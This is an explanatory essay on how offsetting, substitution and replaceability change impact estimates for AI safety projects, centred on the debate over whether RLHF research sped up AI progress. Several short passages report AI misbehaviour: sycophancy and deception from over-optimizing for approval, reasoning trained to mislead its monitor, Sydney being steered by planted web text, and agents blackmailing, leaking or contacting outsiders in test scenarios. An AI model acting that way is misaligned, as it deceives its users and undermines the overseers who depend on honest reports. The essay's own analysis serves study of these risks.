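# Modeling offsetting and substitution effects in impact estimates for AI safety work

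## Gross and net effects of a safety project

People who fund or carry out AI safety work often try to estimate how much a project lowers the chance of serious harm from AI. These impact estimates let them compare projects as different as a new training method and a campaign for a new law. The easiest way to make an estimate is to assume that no one else changes their behavior, but companies, users and other researchers react to safety work, and some of their reactions raise the risk again.

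Take an invented project, a testing method that would cut the chance of some AI disaster from 10% to 8% if nobody changed their behavior in response. That fall of 2 percentage points is the project's gross effect. Now suppose that the developer who adopts the method feels safer and releases its next model sooner, which adds 1 point of risk. The chance of disaster is then 9%, and the project's net effect, the fall in risk that remains after all responses, is 1 point. The offset share is the part of the gross effect lost to responses, here 1 point out of 2, or 0.5. In general:

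net effect = gross effect × (1 − offset share)

| Offset share | Net effect | Risk after all responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 9% |
| 1 | 0 points | 10% |
| 1.25 | −0.5 points | 10.5% |

If the share is 1, the project has no net effect on risk, and if it is above 1, the project raises risk. Someone who knows only that the share is between 0.5 and 1.25 therefore can't tell whether the project helps. This doubt about whether a net effect is good or bad is called sign uncertainty. It is worse than doubt about the effect's size, because a small benefit may still be worth a small price. The share can also fall below 0. If rival developers copy the testing method, risk drops by more than 2 points.

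Correcting for offsets can change how projects rank, because their offset shares differ. A project with a gross effect of 1.2 points and no offset has a larger net effect than the testing method once offsetting halves the testing method's effect. The ranking would stay the same if every project had the same offset share and that share was below 1.

### What the projects do

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems use their abilities as people intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that these intentions may be those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. Misuse safeguards address a different danger, that a model could help someone who wants to do harm. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, and can screen users' inputs and the model's outputs.

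Those safeguards work best while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training and that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues stress how little a developer can do after such a release. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Open weights also let researchers with small budgets study and adapt models they could never afford to train, so restricting releases hinders their work.

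Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an alignment method that comes up repeatedly in arguments about offsets. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model is often erratic and follows instructions badly. In RLHF, people rate or compare its answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe the safety rationale, which is that if raters consistently reward harmless answers, such answers become more likely. This assumes that raters can recognize a good answer and that the reward model reflects their preferences faithfully. Dung and Mai also point out that RLHF makes a raw model more usable. People disagree about its net effect because the same procedure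 makes a developer's product both safer and more attractive.

### Where offsets come from

Risk compensation means using a system more dangerously because it has become safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The equation is only notional, but multiplication is enough to show how compensation works. The testing method cuts the danger of each use by a fifth. If the developer then puts its model to 25% more use, the two changes cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and the risk is back at 10%. With 31% more use, the risk is about 10.5%. A developer might instead compensate by releasing a more capable model. Under some assumptions, a perfectly rational developer would compensate enough to cancel the whole benefit.

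The economist Sam Peltzman published the first systematic test of offsetting in 1975, in a study of the seat belts and other safety devices that US law had begun to require in cars. He concluded that protected drivers drove more recklessly. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* reports that he found any saving of drivers' lives was matched by more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, so total deaths did not change, which implies an offset share of about 1. Later work found a smaller share. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to be much larger. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman calls his own study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics dispute the size of the response, not the basic theory.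 These estimates are based on road deaths, so they cannot establish the size of the offset for AI safety work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads to earlier releases. They replied in 2022 that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, and that false security was something to guard against in future. That reply is less convincing now, because Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025. Such frameworks can make a developer feel confident whether or not they deserve that confidence.

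Crowding out happens when safety work by one party leads another party to do less of it. Suppose a charity pays for ten outside specialists to test a company's models, and the company responds by moving four of its own testers to product work. The offset share is 0.4 if all the testers are equally good, and higher if the company's own testers had better access to the models. The company may still release the same models on the same dates, so an estimator who looks only for risk compensation will miss the loss.

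Substitution is a switch from a restricted model, method or supplier to an unrestricted one. A safeguard on one company's model achieves little against an attacker who can get the same help from an open-weight model. People who assess new releases use a corresponding concept, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, took this approach in its 2024 report on open model weights and included closed models in the baseline. If good substitutes are available, a new model adds little risk, so a safeguard on it also removes little. Bengio and colleagues warn that repeated use of the concept can let small marginal risks accumulate. Ten releases that each add half a point to total risk may each look tolerable compared with the one before, but together they add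 5 points.

A capabilities externality is an advance in general AI ability that safety work causes as a side effect. The term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika, who give training on human preferences as one example. Users prefer smarter models, so fitting a model to their preferences tends to make it smarter. The extra ability becomes an offset when developers put it to dangerous use. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not consider the gain bad in itself, because a more able model may also avoid mistakes. They want researchers to measure it and report it beside the safety result, so that readers can tell whether a method improves safety in particular or the model in general.

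Sometimes the offsetting response comes from the AI model itself, and one failure gets worse as developers reduce another. RLHF can make harmful answers rarer, but Bengio and colleagues report that too much optimization for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic, meaning it flatters users at the expense of accuracy. In their example, a user shows a model a haiku with the wrong syllable count, and the model only praises it. Similarly, training a model to write innocent-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead whoever monitors that reasoning.

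A treatment can also leave other failures unchanged. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that RLHF improved results on tests of machine ethics but not on tests of toxicity, bias, truthfulness or privacy. A lack of improvement is not an offset, but an estimator who treats a gain on one test as a gain in overall safety overstates the gross effect, even before subtracting any offsets.

### Work that someone else would have done

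A replaceability discount reduces an impact estimate to account for work that someone else would have done anyway. The standard example, in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned down the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's own contribution is fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, came to put less weight on this argument, partly because skilled jobs often stay empty when a good candidate declines.

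The replaceability discount works like a probability. If there is a 50% chance that another team would have built the same testing method at the same time, the 2 points become 1. At 100% they become 0, but they can't go lower, whereas a large enough offset share can make the effect negative. The discount also shrinks harm. If a project has a net effect of −0.5 points and there was a 50% chance that another team would have carried it out anyway, it accounts for only −0.25. Replaceability therefore can't turn a good project into a bad one, or the reverse.

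80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives an example of each kind. In a crowded field, someone else would often have done the same work soon afterward, which reduces the credit due to any one person. Crime fell among participants in Scared Straight, an American program that seemed to keep children out of crime. But it fell more slowly than in a comparison group, so the program's net effect was to increase crime.

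In practice, replaceability and crowding out can be hard to tell apart. If a second team drops its plan for a testing method because the first team has started on one, some estimators will count the loss as replaceability and others as crowding out. Either choice is defensible, but an estimate that includes the loss as both subtracts it twice.

### Two risks at once

Removing a risk can reduce total risk by less than the size of that risk, even if nobody changes their behavior in response. Suppose that AI misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that misaligned AI, independently, has a 20% chance. The probability of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%. Eliminating the misuse risk lowers the total to 20%, a reduction of 8 percentage points. The other 2 points (10% of 20%) are the probability that both would have caused a catastrophe, so misaligned AI would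 still cause one without the misuse.

The testing method's effect shrinks in the same way. If it cuts the misuse risk from 10% to 8%, total risk falls from 28% to 26.4%, a gross effect of 1.6 points. An offset share of 0.5 would reduce that to 0.8 points. If someone else eliminated the misalignment risk, the testing method would reduce total risk by the full 2 points before offsetting, so projects against separate risks make each other more valuable.

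The 8-point gain depends heavily on the two risks being independent. Removing the misuse risk would gain nothing if misuse could cause a catastrophe only in futures where misaligned AI also caused one, and all 10 points if the two could never happen together. Dung and Mai do a related calculation for layers of protection. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add no protection. Comparing seven alignment techniques, they tentatively find many shared weaknesses. On that evidence, another technique of a familiar type adds less protection than its success rate in isolation suggests.

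### Four ways to estimate an offset

Nobody can observe an offset share directly, because we can't see what would have happened if no one had reacted. One way to estimate it is to use elasticities. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily someone swaps one good for another when their relative price changes. At an elasticity of 2, if the price of a restricted model rises by 1% relative to an open one, its relative use falls by about 2%. For misuse, the relevant barriers are mostly effort and delay rather than money, and these are hard to measure.

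A general-equilibrium estimate lets all parties' choices adjust to the project and to each other. The modeler writes down what each developer or user wants, works out what they would all do with and without the project, and compares the risk in the two cases. The offset share is an output of the model, but it is only as accurate as the assumed motives.

Explicit offset terms are a simpler method. The estimator lists the expected responses to the project, estimates the size of each, and subtracts them from the gross effect. For example, if the gross effect is 2 points, and an earlier release offsets 0.6 points and the company's reassignment of testers offsets 0.3, then the net effect is 1.1 points and the offset share is 0.45. Anyone can dispute a single estimate, but the calculation treats a response that nobody thought of as zero.

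An estimator who is unsure whether a project's net effect is positive or negative can give a range that includes harm, or put a probability on the project backfiring. For example, an 80% chance of gaining 1 point and a 20% chance of losing half a point give an expected gain of 0.7 points. The expected gain would fall to zero only if the chance of backfiring rose to two in three.

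## The dispute over whether RLHF research did more harm than good

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* defended the work on RLHF that he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. It came out in January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. By then some people in AI safety believed that RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer by making language models more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, argued this in the comments. In a long exchange, he and Christiano tried to work out how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of RLHF, which amounted to estimating a capabilities externality after the fact.

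### The benefits Christiano claimed

Christiano says that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with such training. He expected it to go wrong eventually, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what a very capable system does. But he thought few people would work on the flaws of a method nobody had built.

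He also wanted RLHF as a component of other proposals for supervising stronger systems. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate a model's work. Both require a model to learn from scarce human judgments, as RLHF does. Building RLHF would also show which other research to drop, since some older alignment work was necessary only if RLHF needed far too much human feedback. And it would give safety researchers practice in turning a proposal into a working system.

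The case for RLHF research assumes that training on human evaluations can lead to an approach that works for more capable AI. Christiano grants that if it can't, most of the benefits aren't real, and that this would be a powerful argument against RLHF. The gross effect would then be close to zero, and almost any acceleration would make the net effect negative. He thinks the approach can work, at least for systems modestly beyond human ability, but he doesn't quantify the research's benefits.

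He estimated the harm in a footnote he added long after publication. His "wild" guess was that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during 2017–2020 and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. They cover his part in early language model training as well as RLHF.

### From billions of dollars to weeks

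Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he thought was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

Christiano at first called the figure "totally unreasonable." Many other things had affected spending on AI, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the existence of OpenAI itself. If each received as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation to be explained.

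Habryka responded by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year and that the success of particular products accounted for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount.

Christiano later pointed out that this check was too strict on Habryka. When influences are independent, their variances add, not their standard deviations, and variance is the square of standard deviation. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, it could reflect 100 independent influences of $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². Similarly, if products account for a standard deviation of $50 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion accounts for 4% of that variance rather than 20%.

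Once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, Christiano was probably willing to accept the $10 billion. They then converted it into time:

1. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion, so ChatGPT raised total investment by 2–5%.
2. Christiano guessed that such an increase could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, forward by 1–2 weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he guessed less than a week.
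3. He put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at 1–4 weeks.
4. Habryka thought that ChatGPT's $10 billion would speed up AGI 3–5 times as much per dollar as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. Multiplying 1–2 weeks by 3–5 gives 3–10 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between developers, and arrived at 8–16 weeks.

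The second step is the weakest. If progress were proportional to investment, 2–5% more money for one year would save 1–2.6 weeks. Christiano's lower figure allows for diminishing returns, but neither he nor Habryka calculated how fast returns diminish. Habryka also derived his $10 billion from a budget for annual investment. Unless spending stayed higher in later years, the right starting point is less than a week, and his multiplier then gives at most 3–5 weeks before he adds anything for competition.

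| Estimate by | What it covers | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment for one year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment, if it lasts | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The ChatGPT release | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka remarked that his result wasn't enormously far from Christiano's. But judging RLHF research requires estimating how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, which amounts to at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano thought RLHF's share was much smaller.

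Christiano also doubted that the $10 billion was extra money. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. He therefore preferred to ask how much money had been moved forward in time, and by how long, since getting $10 billion four months early speeds up progress much less than getting $10 billion that would otherwise never have come.

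### Supervised training as the alternative

RLHF's share of the credit for ChatGPT's effect depends on what OpenAI could have used instead. The obvious candidate is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers. Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it this way on good dialogues. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had built it for conversation and made it easy for the public to use. Habryka thought that good examples would have been much harder to produce. He also expected them to give OpenAI less control over what the model said, and he considered controversial remarks the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that their biggest problem was that they ran on far weaker models.

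Two OpenAI models from 2022 seemed to offer a test, since the company had used supervised fine-tuning for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Other commenters objected that the supervised model had also benefited from human feedback, because it had learned from the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and that OpenAI might have used different data for its successor. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. A comparison of average quality would not show this benefit, which may matter most to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

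In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, seemed to provide a better test. It became hostile to some users, and the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best method had produced a product with no commercial future, and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to repair it. One commenter agreed with Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, and thought that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers could have done much better. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those had RLHF. Sydney was also easier to attack than ChatGPT because it could search the web, which let users steer it by planting text for it to find.

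Sydney is therefore a single case. Its bad behavior has several possible causes, and we can only guess how it was trained, so it doesn't show how well supervised training can work. It is some evidence that a large company in a hurry can ship a bad chatbot, which is roughly what Habryka had to imagine happening in a world without RLHF.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, sided with Habryka on this point. Besides Sydney, he cites the tests of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. That GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, although Ngo says it had received supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT had received supervised training before RLHF, so the result combines the gains from both and doesn't directly compare the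 two methods.

Ngo credits the AI evaluation researcher Beth Barnes with pointing out another problem with the InstructGPT result. OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters, so their preference for it probably exaggerates its quality. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, then conceded in the comments that it could bring the hundredfold advantage "a long way down." He also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," but Hassabis was also comparing RLHF with raw networks. There is good evidence that some training on human examples or judgments was essential to ChatGPT, but RLHF's advantage over good supervised training remains uncertain. Habryka's estimated share of one half or more is possible, but nothing in the exchange establishes it.

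### Whether others would have built it anyway

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. As evidence, Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organizations with no ties to Christiano's circle, and he did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

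Ngo's account of the history supports Habryka here. DeepMind used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow, and Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models, led that project. Anthropic built its own assistant as alignment research. So people who described themselves as working on alignment had a large part in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems of 2022. Each could say that someone else would do the work anyway, but the others who would do it were mostly safety researchers who could make the same excuse.

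This affects a funder more than an individual researcher. Suppose three teams are developing the same method, and any one of them alone would bring it to market on the same date. If one team quits, the date doesn't change, so each team's individual effect is zero, but if all three quit, the method arrives later. A researcher choosing a job can reasonably apply a large replaceability discount, but a foundation deciding whether to support the whole agenda, or a community deciding what to discourage, can't apply the same discount to every team.

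One commenter used replaceability to argue against RLHF research. If others would have done the work anyway, he said, it achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened later, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right, since discounting an effect for replaceability can't change its sign.

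Replaceability can help Christiano's case only if it removes more of the harm than of the benefit. He argued that it does, because his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and companies would have developed it by the time it did. The early start gave researchers extra years with the method but gave the industry little. The objection he found most compelling was that those extra years were less useful than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have let others develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited smaller models.

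Habryka raised a related problem of consistency. He recalled that in earlier conversations, RLHF researchers had defended their work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. An estimator who credits them with all of the work's benefit for that reason also has to count all of its harm.

### Whether early progress slows later progress

Christiano had another reason to think the harm was small. If researchers avoid RLHF, people underestimate what AI can do, and progress is faster and more abrupt when they find out. Similarly, if spending is low now, it can grow more quickly later. He called this an overhang and expected it to cancel most of the benefit of going slowly. By this reasoning, speeding up AI progress by a week in 2022 adds less than a week's worth of danger, because slower progress later offsets some of the speedup, at a stage when safety work is more productive.

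Ngo thinks this argument has aged badly. Safety researchers used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else, usually the supply of chips, would hold progress back later. But investment has since poured into chips and data centers, and many of the same people now take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. A commenter defended the overhang argument by restating that if AI reaches a given level of ability earlier, fewer chips exist at that point, so progress from there is slower than it would otherwise have been, even if software drives it. That is logically sound, but it doesn't show how much slower progress would be. Another reply noted that the steepest growth in hardware may now coincide with the most dangerous period.

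### A verdict without a total

Ngo blames alignment researchers for much of the progress in AI capabilities, but he declines to say that the acceleration was bad on balance because he doesn't trust himself to weigh effects on that scale. He objects that researchers claimed to be advancing alignment more than capabilities, did something close to the opposite, and defended themselves with counterfactuals that nobody could check. He wants people to treat such defenses as rationalization unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity.

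Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI systems, objected in the comments on Ngo's essay that Ngo treats the benefits of alignment research as close to zero. Marks accepts that this research sped up commercialization, but writes that today's models could cause far more havoc than they do. He agrees with Christiano that RLHF was the right first step, though he calls the overhang arguments bad or half-baked. Ngo answered that measuring the benefit would require the same unreliable counterfactuals. Ngo can refuse to calculate a total without contradicting himself, but then his history shows only that the externality was large, not that the offset share was above 1.

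In a different exchange under the essay, Ngo learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train a model to summarize text. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking that the research was a reasonable bet at the time and looks bad only in hindsight. The distinction matters when choosing what to fund next, because a bad outcome from a reasonable bet is weaker evidence against similar projects than a bad outcome that people should have foreseen.

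### How much harm a week does

Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated how much risk a week of acceleration adds, and without that estimate nobody can weigh the harm from acceleration against the benefits of the research. Christiano came closest when he wrote that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm and might even be good, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was going on in 2018. This suggests that losing a week adds less risk early on than it does once dangerous systems exist and many people are working on safety.

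The calculation itself is short. If RLHF research has a gross effect of *b* percentage points, brings powerful AI forward by *w* weeks, and each of those weeks adds *r* points of risk, then:

net effect = *b* − *w* × *r*

offset share = *w* × *r* / *b*

The research breaks even when *w* = *b* / *r*. With invented values of 0.05 points for the gross effect *b* and 0.01 points per week for the rate *r* (about half a point per year), the break-even point is 5 weeks. The table gives the offset share for three amounts of acceleration due to RLHF, at this rate and at rates ten times lower and higher.

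| Acceleration due to RLHF | 0.001 points per week | 0.01 points per week | 0.1 points per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 8 weeks | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |

At the lowest rate, the research reduces risk even if Habryka is right about the number of weeks, and at the highest, it raises risk even if RLHF shortened timelines by only one week. The number of weeks determines the sign only in the middle column. Habryka's figures imply a minimum of 4–8 weeks for RLHF, which gives an offset share between 0.8 and 1.6 in that column, so even someone who accepted his estimate couldn't be sure that the research did more harm than good. The assumed benefit matters just as much. If it were 0.005 points instead of 0.05, every offset share in the table would be ten times higher.

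Measuring the harm in weeks also leaves some of it out. Habryka worried at least as much that ChatGPT had drawn in more competitors, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AGI labs and would make regulation harder. A commenter thought that large companies might instead welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford, and that a sudden shock could make the public demand regulation. RLHF may also have led developers to release models more boldly. An estimator would have to add a separate term for each of these effects or raise *r* to include them, but not both.

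Acceleration can make RLHF research a worse choice than another agenda before it makes RLHF research harmful on net. Suppose that another agenda, with no commercial use, has a gross effect of 0.02 points and causes no acceleration. At the middle rate, RLHF research has a net effect of 0.04 points if it speeds up AI development by one week and 0.01 if it does so by four. A funder should prefer the other agenda once the acceleration exceeds three weeks, even though RLHF research would still reduce risk at four.

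## Experiments that measure a safety method's side effects

Christiano and Habryka were guessing at RLHF's side effects years after the work. Researchers can measure some side effects while developing a method by comparing a treated model with an untreated one. They have looked for gains in general ability and for new failures that appear as the method reduces an old one.

### Reporting the capability gain beside the safety gain

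More capable models often do better on safety tests without any work aimed at safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. A researcher who improves anomaly detection may therefore have only built a more accurate classifier.

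This is why they want each study to report its capability gain, measured by an indicator such as image classification accuracy, alongside its safety gain. Suppose that ordinary classifiers gain 2 points on an anomaly detection test for each point of accuracy, and a new method adds 5 points of detection and 1 point of accuracy. Any other way of gaining that point of accuracy would have added 2 of the 5 detection points, so the method's own contribution to safety is 3 points. If the method had added the same 5 points of detection but 2.5 points of accuracy, its contribution would have been zero.

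Hendrycks and Mazeika advise cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general ability almost unchanged. One objection is that some long-term safety problems can be studied only in more capable models. They reply that many important problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can wait for others to develop them. Christiano considered a similar argument for waiting the strongest objection to his own early start on RLHF.

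### Correlations between safety and capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the same idea to a whole field. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, a developer could do better on just by building a more capable model. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting that kind of gain as progress in safety. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
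2. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.
3. They found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varies most between models. It captured 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56 and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.
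4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

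| Research area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 |
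| | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resistance to misleading or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity | −0.81 to −0.88 |

By these figures, work on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), bias or dangerous knowledge is easier to tell apart from ordinary AI progress than work on human preferences or truthfulness. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general ability, and that researchers should prefer the others.

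The choice of benchmark can matter more than the research area. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways and compared each with the models' accuracy. The correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for the other measure. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes accurate and confident, so a more accurate model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration is no better. On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions whose answers are clear from the text and −0.37 for ambiguous questions. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting the score on the clear questions as a measure of safety.

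### Why a correlation is not an offset share

MT-Bench's correlation of 0.79 describes how safety scores differ between more and less capable models. An offset share would depend on what happens to a model's ability, and then to risk, when someone improves its safety, so the 0.79 does not mean that work on human preferences loses 79% of its benefit to faster AI progress. The weapons benchmarks, for example, have strongly negative correlations because capable models know more dangerous facts. If −0.86 were an offset share, the net effect of a method that removed such facts would be 1.86 times its gross effect, which there is no reason to expect.

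A rank correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the differences in scores. If each more capable model scored only a hundredth of a point higher on a safety test, the correlation would still be 1. Even a direct measurement of a method's capability gain doesn't measure how much risk that gain adds. In the RLHF example, one week of acceleration at the middle rate gave an offset share of 0.2, and that share would be the same whether the benchmark's correlation was 0.1 or 0.9.

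A high correlation does support a replaceability discount. If every new generation of models does better on TruthfulQA, developers will probably raise the scores without help from safety researchers. Ren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend working on problems that will remain as models grow. Suppose a project on misconceptions has a gross effect of 2 points, but there is a 70% chance that ordinary progress would have achieved the same thing. The project is then worth 0.6 points. A project on jailbreaks with a gross effect of 1 point and a 10% chance is worth 0.9, so the discount reverses the ranking.

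One objection to this use is that ordinary progress may raise a benchmark score without solving the rare, dangerous cases. Ren and colleagues respond that, if this happens, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture those cases. If so, the discount applies to work that aims at the benchmark, and an estimator can't extend it to everything in the same research area.

### Later studies of the correlations

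The models in *Safetywashing* are old, and most of its tests have a model answer questions rather than act. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. They again found that the correlation between safety and capability scores depended on the measure. One benchmark, R-Judge, shows a model records of agents' actions and asks whether each record is unsafe. The models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.16 with those scores.

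The 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. With seven models, they also seemed to find a trade-off between recognizing safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their largest correlations are probably not accidents of a small sample, but the difference between 0.29 and 0.33 is not meaningful.

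Models' safe behavior seems less closely tied to their general ability than their safety knowledge is. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behavior and a model's rating by users. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between models' general knowledge and their avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. If ordinary progress in AI doesn't make models behave more safely, impact estimates for work on safe behavior should use a smaller replaceability discount.

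Safety benchmarks that share a label may also measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and reports that those for the same capability usually rank models in a similar order. But benchmarks labeled as measuring refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. These could still be good tests of different parts of a broad concept, but a table of correlations by research area would then depend on which benchmark represents each area.

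### When fixing one failure causes another

A developer can learn how safety training affects a model's other behavior by testing the model before and after removing that training. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave models documents that suggested wrongdoing in an organization and recorded how often the models contacted outsiders. The researchers then repeated the test on versions of the models with the safety training removed.

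| Model | With safety training | With safety training removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 8B | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen Coder | 7.2% | 5.0% |

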